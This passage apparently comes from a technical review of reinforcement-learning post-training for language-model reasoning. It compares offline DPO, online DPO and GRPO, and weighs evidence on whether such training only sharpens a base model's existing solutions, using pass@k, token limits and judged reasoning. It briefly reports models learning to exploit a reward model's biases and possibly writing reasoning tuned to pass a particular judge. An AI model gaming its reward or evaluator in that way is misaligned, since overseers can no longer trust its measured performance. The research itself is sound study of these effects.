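In offline DPO, the pairs reflect the success rates at the time of sampling. If training raises the success rate from 2% to 20% on all 1,000 problems in the example, eight new samples per problem would yield pairs on 832 problems, but the stored set still covers only 149. If the success rate rises from 50% to 98%, the stored set covers 992 problems, but most of its incorrect answers are mistakes the model no longer makes, and it has few examples of the mistakes that remain.

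Online DPO replaces the pairs as training goes on. In the loop that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the developer samples several answers from the current model, scores them, pairs the best with the worst, applies the DPO loss and repeats. With a verifier, the developer can instead pair a random correct answer with a random incorrect one, as Lanchantin and colleagues did. Because each round samples new answers from the updated model, a problem that yields no pair early in training can yield one later.

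*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) offered an early explanation of why training on fresh samples from the current model helps. It groups this method with training that lowers the probability of bad answers, because both are mode-seeking, meaning they quickly concentrate probability on some good answers. Imitating a fixed set of answers instead trains the model to cover all of them. Offline DPO lowers the probability of bad answers but doesn't use fresh samples. Later experiments on problems with a verifier measured how much this hurts performance.

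### Offline DPO, online DPO and GRPO compared

Lanchantin and colleagues varied only how often they updated the model that generated the samples. For each benchmark, they averaged accuracy over 50 answers per problem.

| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| DPO, updated every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
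| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO, updated every step | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain on MATH500. Updating every 100 steps recovered the rest, so the samples did not have to come from the latest model. Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, which suggests that the source of the samples mattered more here than the choice between these two losses. However, DPO was harder to keep stable. Its answers were more likely to become very short and less accurate if the reference model stayed fixed while the current model was updated.

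*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) compared offline DPO with GRPO at three model sizes. The models acted as judges, picking the one fully correct program from a list of two to five. GRPO beat DPO by 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.7 points at 14 billion. At the smallest size, DPO scored below random guessing, largely because only 43% of its outputs contained a readable verdict. At the largest size, DPO used about a fifth as much compute per training step as GRPO.

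In this study, a version of GRPO that made several updates on each batch of samples did worse than regular GRPO, scoring 75.3% against 80.5% at the largest size. Venkatkrishna and colleagues say their results differ from Lanchantin's because the earlier study used the original GRPO recipe and a model without long reasoning.

Training on fresh samples can also work worse than training on stored ones when a learned reward model scores them. In *CroCo* (2026), offline DPO raised a 9-billion-parameter model's average score on Danish tasks by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting level. *CroCo* attributes the weaker online result to the model learning to exploit the reward model's biases. A program that checks a final number is harder to exploit, so the result is weak evidence against online DPO on mathematics.

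### Does a stronger base model need fresh pairs less?

The narrowing gap in *Aletheia* might suggest so. A larger model usually starts with a higher success rate, but it also differs in other ways, such as how reliably it keeps to the required answer format, and the study can't separate these effects.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K. Li built the DPO pairs from the models' own answers and used the data set's reference solutions for ordinary fine-tuning.

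| Model size | Before | Offline DPO | Fine-tuning on reference solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6% | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2% | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| 3 billion | 10.7% | 14.4% | 18.4% |
| 7 billion | 75.8% | 83.9% | 76.4% |

DPO gained most at 1.5 billion parameters, where the starting score was 31.2%, and less where it was 75.8%. This is consistent with the supply of preference pairs peaking at middling success rates, but the table is weak evidence for it. The 3-billion-parameter model got 62.9% of the answers right under lenient marking and only 10.7% when the answer had to be in the exact format, so much of what Li measured was formatting. The largest model also trained only a small set of added parameters, unlike the others in the table. A variant of GRPO reached 58.0% at 1.5 billion parameters, nine points above offline DPO, but Li reports no such run at 7 billion,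 so the study can't show whether the advantage of online training shrinks as the model improves.

*Sequent-Prover* (2026) compared DPO with imitation on formal reasoning problems at 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. At every size, DPO mainly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve. At 4 billion parameters, the DPO and imitation models solved the same 7,213 problems at least once, while the DPO model alone solved another 25 and the imitation model alone another 8. One would expect this if the preference pairs come from problems with mixed results, but the comparison doesn't show how the gain depends on the starting success rate.

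No experiment seems to have compared offline DPO, online DPO and GRPO at different base-model success rates while keeping model size, answer format and training budget fixed. Lanchantin and colleagues used a single starting model, and Le Roux and colleagues changed the data's balance by selecting examples. The claim that success rates near 50% suit DPO best therefore rests mostly on the arithmetic of how many pairs they supply, as does the claim that rare correct answers make likelihood displacement more harmful.

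## Does training only make the base model's existing solutions more frequent?

GRPO, rejection fine-tuning and DPO all rely on correct answers that the model has sampled itself, so it's plausible that they only make such answers more frequent. The sharpening claim is that outcome-reward training raises the success rate on problems the base model can already solve but doesn't enable it to solve new ones.

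The claim needs a limit on the number of tries, because a language model gives almost any answer some probability above zero and would solve every problem with unlimited tries. As Yue and colleagues point out, so would a program that picked tokens at random. Researchers therefore compare pass@k before and after training at a large but practical k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes two possible outcomes. If pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k stays level or falls, training has mainly shifted probability among solutions the base model could already reach. If the trained model can solve problems in k tries that the base model failed to solve in k tries, training has expanded the set of problems the model can solve.

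Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and training raises one success rate to 60% and lowers the other to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 30%, but average pass@256 falls from 92% to 61%, because the model now usually fails the second problem on all 256 tries.

### The crossing curves

The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from Yue and colleagues, who sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem from models before and after training.

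| Subject | Starting models | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC23 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Most of the trained models had been released by other groups, and most had been trained with GRPO. The base models got the same prompts as the trained ones, without worked examples.

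The trained models led when k was small, but the base models caught up at tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. The pattern was the same for programming and images. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found much the same with a newer model, Qwen3-4B. On 120 AIME problems, its trained version led at every reported k up to 128, but at k = 256 the two were nearly level, with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model.

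Yue and colleagues also followed one training run, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 held-out ones from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
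| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

From step 150 to step 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by two points. On held-out problems, most of the narrowing (the drop in pass@256) came after most of the gain in pass@1. The first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4.

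Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, report a similar pattern for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Between the fifth and twentieth passes over the MATH training problems, its average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They explain this with the slope of pass@k with respect to p, the model's chance of solving a problem in one try. The slope is k(1 − p)^(k−1), which at k = 256 is about 20 when p is 1% and practically zero when p is 12.5%. A problem that the model solves once in eight tries is therefore almost certain to be solved in 256. More training on it can hardly raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, which lowers pass@256 on other problems.

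### How much the supporting analyses can bear

Crossing curves compare averages, so they don't show whether the trained model solves the same problems as the base model. Yue and colleagues listed the solved problems for two pairs of models. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On about 50 consecutive LiveCodeBench problems, both models in the second pair solved 19, the base model alone solved four more, and the trained model alone solved one. These lists fit the sharpening claim well, but they are short, and a problem near the limit of either model can enter or leave a list by chance. Lucky guesses and the token limit on each try can also change the lists.

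Even if two models solve the same problems, they may reason differently. Yue and colleagues tested this with perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For an answer of T tokens it is

exp(−(1/T) × sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens).

Yue and colleagues picked two AIME problems at random and sampled 16 answers to each from the base model and 16 from the trained one. The trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the more predictable of the base model's own answers. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model.

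The test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It used only two problems, and it measured perplexity, which averages over all tokens, so a few decisive ones hardly affect it. If 40 tokens in a 1,000-token answer become ten times less likely, perplexity rises by only about 10%, but the whole answer becomes 10⁴⁰ times less likely. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that a few tokens do matter this much. They let the base model write AIME answers but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 18.4%, or 90.5% of the way to the trained model's 19.3%.

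Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, on the same base model and problems. Held-out pass@1 ranged from 23.8% to 28.1%, more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. They read this gap as room for improvement, since training that sharpened the base model perfectly would let it solve on the first try whatever it now solves in 256 tries. The comparison suggests that the choice among these algorithms matters little. But all six used eight samples per problem, so the comparison can't rule out gains from a different way of exploring. Raising the number of samples to 32 improved pass@128 slightly, but the base model still scored higher.

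The same comparison provides little evidence that training *narrows* what a model can solve, because coverage had hardly changed at that stage of training. Held-out pass@256 was between 67.0% and 69.7% for the six trained models and 69.1% for the base model, and on MATH500 all six scored slightly above the base model.

Lost randomness is one cause of the narrowing seen elsewhere, but it doesn't seem to be the only one. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained models' temperature until their outputs were as random as the base model's, pass@k improved a little but still fell short of the base model's.

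### Problems gained and lost

The average can stay stable while many problems switch between solved and unsolved. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore counted the problems that only one model in each pair solved. They tested the models on mathematics, programming, science, factual questions and logic puzzles, mostly with 1,024 to 16,384 tries per problem. They tested the last two models in the table only on mathematics, and used 256 tries per problem for OLMo-2.

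| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |
| Open Vision Reasoner 7B | 781 | 3 | 4 |

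Every model lost more problems than it gained. If each problem counts as an independent test, the difference is small enough to be chance in the last three rows, but far too large to be chance for ProRL.

The ratio of losses to gains can mislead, because the base models had many more problems to lose than to gain. ProRL's starting model solved 2,563 of the 3,404 problems and failed the other 841. Version 2 lost 6.8% of the 2,563 and gained 5.7% of the 841. So a problem that the base model had failed in thousands of tries was almost as likely to become solvable as a solved problem was to be lost. Some of these changes are sampling noise, but the figures don't support the strict claim that training never adds anything.

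The effect of training differs between puzzles. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised single-try success from 12% to 96%, but both it and the base model reached 100% with 2,048 tries, which is pure sharpening. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL raised single-try success from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 tries it solved only 30% of the problems, while the base model solved 40%.

### The contrast with distillation

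If outcome-reward training is limited to solutions the model can already produce, training on another model's solutions should not have the same limit. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained by reinforcement learning and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model solved a much larger share of problems within k attempts than the base model did, at every k.

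This comparison changes the training data as well as the method. Wu and colleagues instead trained the same starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same problem collection, DeepMath-103K, once by imitating worked solutions and once with DAPO. The table gives pass@256.

| Benchmark | Before | Imitation | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| AMC23 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
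| MATH500 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 95.2% |
| Minerva | 63.2% | 66.9% | 55.1% |
| Olympiad | 78.2% | 81.8% | 72.9% |

With a single try per problem, DAPO sometimes did better than imitation. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% and imitation scored 36.0%. Imitation was thus better at expanding the range of problems the model could solve, while DAPO was sometimes better at making the model solve them reliably. Even this comparison doesn't give both methods the same help, because the worked solutions used for imitation contain information that a mark of right or wrong doesn't.

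### Sampling from a sharpened base model

If training only sharpens the base model's distribution, sharpening that distribution directly should give the same result. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this without any training or verifier. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw each complete answer with a probability proportional to its base-model probability raised to the power α = 4. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

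Lowering the temperature differs from power sampling because it sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model picks one opening word 40% of the time, which always leads to the same answer, and another 60% of the time, which leads to three answers with an overall probability of 20% each. With α = 2, lowering the temperature squares the probabilities of the two openings, 0.4 and 0.6, and rescales them, which cuts the chance of the first opening to 31%. Power sampling squares the probabilities of the complete answers instead, which raises that chance to 57%, because 0.4² is more than three times 0.2². Power sampling therefore favours openings that lead to one very likely answer over openings that lead to many unlikely ones.

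Nobody can compute these probabilities for all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate them:

1. Let the model write a block of 192 tokens.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and have the model rewrite everything after it.
3. Keep the new version or the old one at random, with odds that depend on how likely the base model finds each.
4. Repeat the rewriting ten times, then add the next block.

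On MATH500 this takes nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. In the comparison below, GRPO trained on MATH problems only.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
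| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

On MATH500, power sampling came within four points of GRPO for both Qwen models, and its pass@k did not drop below the base model's at large k. Power sampling beat GRPO on programming, but the GRPO models had been trained on a different subject. The Phi result is weak evidence about training in general, because GRPO barely improved that model.

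Lowering the base model's sampling temperature alone produced more than half of GRPO's gain on MATH500, so the measured gain depends heavily on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues used a base model sampled at a temperature of 0.6 as their baseline. Against it, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of training's gain on MATH500 for three newer pairs of models. It brought no consistent gain on the harder AIME problems. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 with ordinary sampling and 9.6% with power sampling, while the trained model scored 23.1%.

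One likely reason is that power sampling favours answers to which the base model assigns high probability, right or wrong, whereas outcome-reward training favours answers that pass the check. These coincide when the most likely answers tend to be correct, which is often not the case on hard problems. The approximation also works less well on long answers, and the share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. So the AIME result shows that this sampler can't replace training on hard problems, but an exact version might do better.

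### Results that point the other way

Many of the studies behind the sharpening claim trained for only a few hundred steps. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) cites the objection that this is too short for a model to find new ways of reasoning. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported that much longer training widens the range of problems a model can solve, especially in areas where the base model is weak. They started from a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained it using GRPO. To keep the answers varied over a long run, they added dynamic sampling, a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model.

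The counts in *The Invisible Leash?* come from the same family of models, and the paper shares four authors with ProRL. The counts support part of the original claim. Of the 48 problems that version 2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, including graph colouring with 20 vertices, version 1 kept its lead up to the largest number of tries. But version 2 also lost 113 problems outside mathematics, more than the 39 it gained there.

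Longer training doesn't widen coverage by itself. Wu and colleagues trained another 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO. By step 30, it could solve 13 Olympiad problems that it couldn't solve before training, but it could no longer solve 22 that it previously could. By step 300, it had gained only 5 problems and lost 61. If ProRL's longer training helped, its measures for keeping answers varied probably mattered as well.

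Chen and colleagues argue that falling averages hide real learning. They retested the problems that their base model had failed in all 256 tries after each pass of ordinary training. The model began to solve some of them, mostly early on, but stopped solving a larger number of other problems. A few of the new successes must be luck, since even 256 failures don't show that a success rate is zero. In another experiment, they updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Those updates contain only penalties, so the gain may come from more varied answers rather than new skills.

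Their main method gives most of the weight to problems with few or no successes. It matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks tested, with slightly lower pass@1 than GRPO. On OlympiadBench, for example, pass@256 stayed at 78.5% and pass@1 rose from 28.5% to 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO. So training does not have to reduce coverage.

At a much larger scale, *Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked pass@1024 while training a trillion-parameter pretrained model. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. *Ring-Zero* interprets this as discovery followed by sharpening. Part of the early rise could also come from learning to finish answers in the required format, which purely pretrained models often fail to do. *Ring-Zero* describes the early gains as dormant abilities from pretraining and calls the base model's knowledge a rigid upper bound.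 Its disagreement with Yue and colleagues is therefore partly about whether a model already has an ability that never appears in 1,024 tries.

#### A search agent

Yue and colleagues suggested that models might gain more from tasks in which they act repeatedly and see the results. *KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, offers evidence from such a task, in which an agent searches a collection of documents many times before it answers. The base model was GLM 4.5 Air, and one version was trained for three rounds to write reports from biomedical papers.

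The test had 65 questions, and each report was scored by the share of required facts it contained. The trained agent's best score in two attempts was, on average, higher than the base model's best in sixteen. *KARL* presents this as proof that the agent solves problems the base model can't, but the scores give partial credit, so a higher average could just mean that the agent's reports were somewhat more complete.

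Sixteen attempts is also far fewer than the hundreds at which Yue and colleagues often saw the curves cross. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, the trained model still led by 39.4% to 31.0% at sixteen attempts, but the lead was gone at 256. A trained agent that needs an eighth as many attempts is much more useful, but sharpening could produce the same result.

*KARL* also reports on a second version of the agent, which was trained to find hard-to-identify facts. The base model had failed some of the candidate training questions in all sixteen attempts, and the developers excluded such questions from training. After training, the agent solved 37.2% of them at least once in sixteen attempts, so it had clearly learned something that carried over to harder questions. But a question with a 4% success rate goes unsolved in sixteen attempts about half the time, so the base model might have solved many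 of these questions given more attempts.

Sharpening is also harder to distinguish from new ability on long tasks. If an agent has to get 50 steps in a row right, raising its reliability from 90% to 99% per step raises its success rate on the whole task from 0.5% to 61%, even though the base model already got each step right most of the time.

### Where most of the gain lies

Both sides accept that most of the measured improvement is on problems the base model already solves some of the time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes an emerging consensus that training sharpens the base model's behaviour where it already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

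*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training, when always choosing the most likely next token, and got right afterwards. Before training, the model's average success rate on these problems was already 23.5%, and it solved each one at least once in 64 samples.

ProRL is a harder test because its developers designed it to go beyond the base model. Even if version 2 solved its 48 newly gained problems on every try, they would add only 1.4 points to its average success rate over the 3,404 problems. On the mathematics benchmarks, ProRL's single-try accuracy rose by 10.9 points, from 54.5% to 65.4%.

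## Does counting solved problems measure new ability?

Most of the evidence on sharpening uses pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if even one of k answers is correct, including by luck. The count also depends on how many tokens each answer may use, and on chance when a model rarely solves a problem. These factors can make training seem to add more or less new ability than it does.

### Lucky answers

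The answer to every AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that ignored the question and picked one of these numbers at random would be right 0.1% of the time. The probability that it would hit the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries is

1 − 0.999^1024 ≈ 64%,

so it would solve about 19 of 30 problems. With 256 tries the figure is 23%, and with 16 tries it is under 2%.

Real models don't guess uniformly. A model that has narrowed the answer to 50 values and picks one at random each time is almost certain to find the right one in 256 tries, while a model that always gives the same wrong answer never will. The model with more varied answers, usually the base model, is therefore more likely to be right by luck. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues found that the Qwen3-4B base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 tries at an AIME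 problem, compared with 8.0 for its trained version.

But guessing can't explain all the crossing curves. Yue and colleagues' base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, and they point out that a random program almost never passes a set of unit tests.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a stricter count, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its tries. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1). At k = 1,024, half the weight falls on values of τ below 0.07%, which is less than the random guesser's success rate. Cover@τ measures reliability well, but it doesn't distinguish lucky guesses from a rare skill. Setting τ at 10% would exclude the guesser, but also a sound solution that a model finds once in 50 tries.

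### Requiring correct reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) count an answer as a success only if both the result and the reasoning are correct. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, is the usual pass@k estimate with this stricter definition. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its answer.

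Wen and colleagues compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which the DAPO team had trained from it. They used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to judge the reasoning in each answer several times. They reported results under three rules, which accepted the reasoning if at least one, a majority or all of the verdicts were favourable.

The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as usual, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was widest on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, because the base model also found sound solutions when given enough tries. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems. The evidence that training helps at every K therefore comes from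 60 AIME problems and one pair of models.

The result also depends on the judge's accuracy. Wen and colleagues inspected problems where a few answers were right but the judge had rejected all the reasoning, and they agreed with the rejections. Wrongly accepted reasoning is harder to rule out, and it becomes more likely with more tries. Suppose a model guesses the right answer in 1% of tries and the judge accepts the reasoning for one in twenty of those guesses. In 1,024 tries, there is a 40% chance that the judge accepts at least one guess. If the base model guesses more than the trained model, such errors would mostly help the base model, so they can't easily explain the trained model's lead.

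A better explanation could be that the judge rejects sound but terse reasoning. In the 2025 version of the paper, Wen and colleagues define correct reasoning as accurate and complete, so an answer that skips steps may not qualify. They also acknowledge that the model may have learned to write reasoning in which this particular judge finds no errors.

Yue and colleagues manually checked the reasoning on problems that a model solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of its tries.

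| Benchmark and model | Hard problems checked | With at least one valid solution |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, base | 25 | 24 |
| GSM8K, trained | 25 | 23 |
| AIME 2024, base | 6 | 5 |
| AIME 2024, trained | 6 | 4 |

The table omits a seventh AIME problem that the base model solved, because skipped steps made the reasoning hard to judge. On GSM8K, guessing clearly explains very little. The AIME counts are too small to tell how much it explains there, since five out of six is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The hand check also did not cover AIME 2025, where the judge model found the largest gap.

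Programming results can be compared without a judge. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B beat its distilled starting model on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, with up to 1,024 tries. This is better evidence of wider coverage than the judged mathematics results, but only for competitive programming. *The Invisible Leash?* tested the same trained model on a wider set of subjects and found that it lost more problems than it gained.

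#### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for the final answer can favour sound reasoning. Let c be the share of samples with correct reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α, and flawed reasoning does so with a lower probability β. In a large group, the average GRPO advantage is then

- (1 − c)(α − β)/σ for samples with correct reasoning
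- −c(α − β)/σ for samples with flawed reasoning.

Training therefore favours correct reasoning on average, even though the verifier doesn't check the reasoning. But if c is zero, training has no correct reasoning to reinforce, so this argument is compatible with sharpening.

A group of answers also provides no training signal once all of them are correct, because each answer then has zero advantage. After 400 steps of the paper's own DAPO run, the model solved most of its mastered training problems almost every time, but for the median problem only about 70% of the correct answers had sound reasoning.

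### Token limits and chance

An answer that hits the token limit before reaching a result counts as wrong. Base models often write longer answers than their trained versions, so a tight limit lowers their scores more. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) compared DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model trained on mathematics, with its base model on 1,000 problems, with up to 64 tries per problem.

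| Token limit | Base answers cut off | Trained answers cut off | Does the base model overtake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | No |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Apparently, but the evidence is too weak to confirm it |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Yes |

The same two models thus support opposite conclusions at different token limits.

Random error is a problem even when the limit is generous. The estimates for k = 60 and k = 61 use the same samples, so their errors are almost identical. Separate error bars at each k therefore can't establish that two curves cross. Yang instead calculates a confidence band for the difference between the curves across the whole range of k. To confirm a crossing, the band must lie entirely above zero at some small k and entirely below zero at a larger one.

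Of nine released models tested at limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, only one narrowly met this standard, and none did after a correction for testing several models. The nine included four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues used. The curves may still cross for models that failed the test, but the data can't confirm it.

Some crossings held up under better conditions. On 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens, two 1.5-billion-parameter models, including ProRL, fell behind their base model somewhere between about 11 and 63 tries. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss within 128 tries. Yang also tested four GRPO runs from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 3,000 problems. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 tries and were still behind at 4,096.

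The losses came from a small share of problems. The base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 tries. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 tries and the other in none. In the models that Yang examined, about 2% to 3% of the problems the base model had solved were never solved after training. On these, the trained model usually finished its answer but kept arriving at the same wrong result. It still failed on most of them when given up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning as a start.

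### Finishing, reliability and reach

*What Outcome RL Buys* examines gains in pass@1, where token limits matter just as much. It compares 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. All the starting models were thinking models, which already write long reasoning before they answer. Each model wrote eight answers per problem, and the study divides the change in pass@1 into three parts:

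- **Finishing** is the change in the share of answers completed within the token limit, multiplied by the trained model's accuracy on completed answers.
- **Reliability** is the change in accuracy on completed answers, multiplied by the base model's completion rate.
- **Reach** is what the trained model scores on problems where the base model completed all eight answers and got them all wrong, minus what the base model scores on problems where the reverse happened.

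The study excludes problems the base model left unsolved before calculating finishing and reliability, so that nothing is counted twice and the three parts add up to the total change. On physics problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, for example, the second version of ProRL raised the completion rate from 45% to 99%. Its score rose by 17.8 points. Finishing contributed 20.3 points, reliability −2.6 and reach zero. Reliability fell partly because the newly completed problems were harder. On problems that both models completed, reliability rose by 2.3 points.

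Across the models at limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, differences in how often they finished made up 82% of the change, counting both gains and losses. The base models mostly failed because they ran out of tokens, not because they lacked knowledge. The study picked problems on which a trained model finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens. It used half of the samples to pick the problems and the other half to score them. At that limit, the trained models scored 68% on these problems and the base models scored 44%, but the base models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens.

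Sixteen of the 20 models had trained under limits that their base models rarely hit. At those limits, reliability added an average of 3.2 points to physics scores, and finishing added 0.2. Reach averaged 0.3 points over all 20 models and did not exceed 2.1 points on any of the four physics and mathematics sets.

#### Checking the apparent new solutions

The study then checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. For 121 of them, it drew 56 more answers from the base model and examined whatever remained unsolved:

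| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| The base model solved the problem with more samples | 87 |
| The difference disappeared when both models wrote new answers | 22 |
| The answers differed only in form, such as the choice of units | 9 |
| The trained model had solved real physics that the base model had not | 3 |

Reading the other 23 cases, without resampling, added two more. So five of the 144 held up, or 3.5%.

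This figure is probably too low as a general estimate. The main physics set contained only problems that another 8-billion-parameter model solved at least sometimes, which excluded many of the problems where new ability would show most clearly. On 671 physics problems without that filter, there were 448 cases in which a trained model solved a problem that its base model did not. In 162 of these (36%), the trained model solved the problem again in 24 more samples and the base model still failed. There were 289 cases in which only the base model succeeded, and 70 of them (24%) held up under the same test. This leaves the trained models ahead by about five problems per pair. Only some of the solutions in the surviving cases were read, so the true number may be smaller.

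Eight samples are also too few to show that a model can't solve a problem. Subtracting the base model's wins corrects for this on average, but it can't show what the base model would solve in hundreds of tries.

The definition of reach can also undercount new ability. If the base model never solves a problem but leaves even one answer unfinished, any gain on that problem counts as finishing or reliability. Counting such problems as unsolved by the base model would raise ProRL's reach at 8,000 tokens from about zero to 6.7 points. But when given 64,000 tokens, the base models solved 37 of the 84 such cases that ProRL and two other models trained under tight limits had solved.

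The conclusion also applies only to thinking models, which had often learned from a stronger model's reasoning before outcome-reward training began. Outcome-reward training could add more when it starts from a model that has only been pretrained.

### Why newly solved problems fade

Even identical models will solve different problems by chance. Suppose two models each have a 5% success rate on every one of 1,000 problems and write eight answers to each. On average, each model will solve 223 problems that the other misses. Counting only the problems that the second model solved and the first missed would seem to show a large gain in ability, even though the models are identical.

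The success rates on such problems are misleading too, because the researcher picked problems that the method had already solved. Zhang and colleagues tested a hybrid method in which the base model writes the answer but borrows a few of the trained model's tokens. With 16 tries per problem, the hybrid solved eight AIME problems at least once that neither the base model nor the trained model solved. It got 12 of 128 answers right on those eight problems, or 9.4%. When they increased the number of samples to 256 per problem, its accuracy on the same problems fell to 3.6%.

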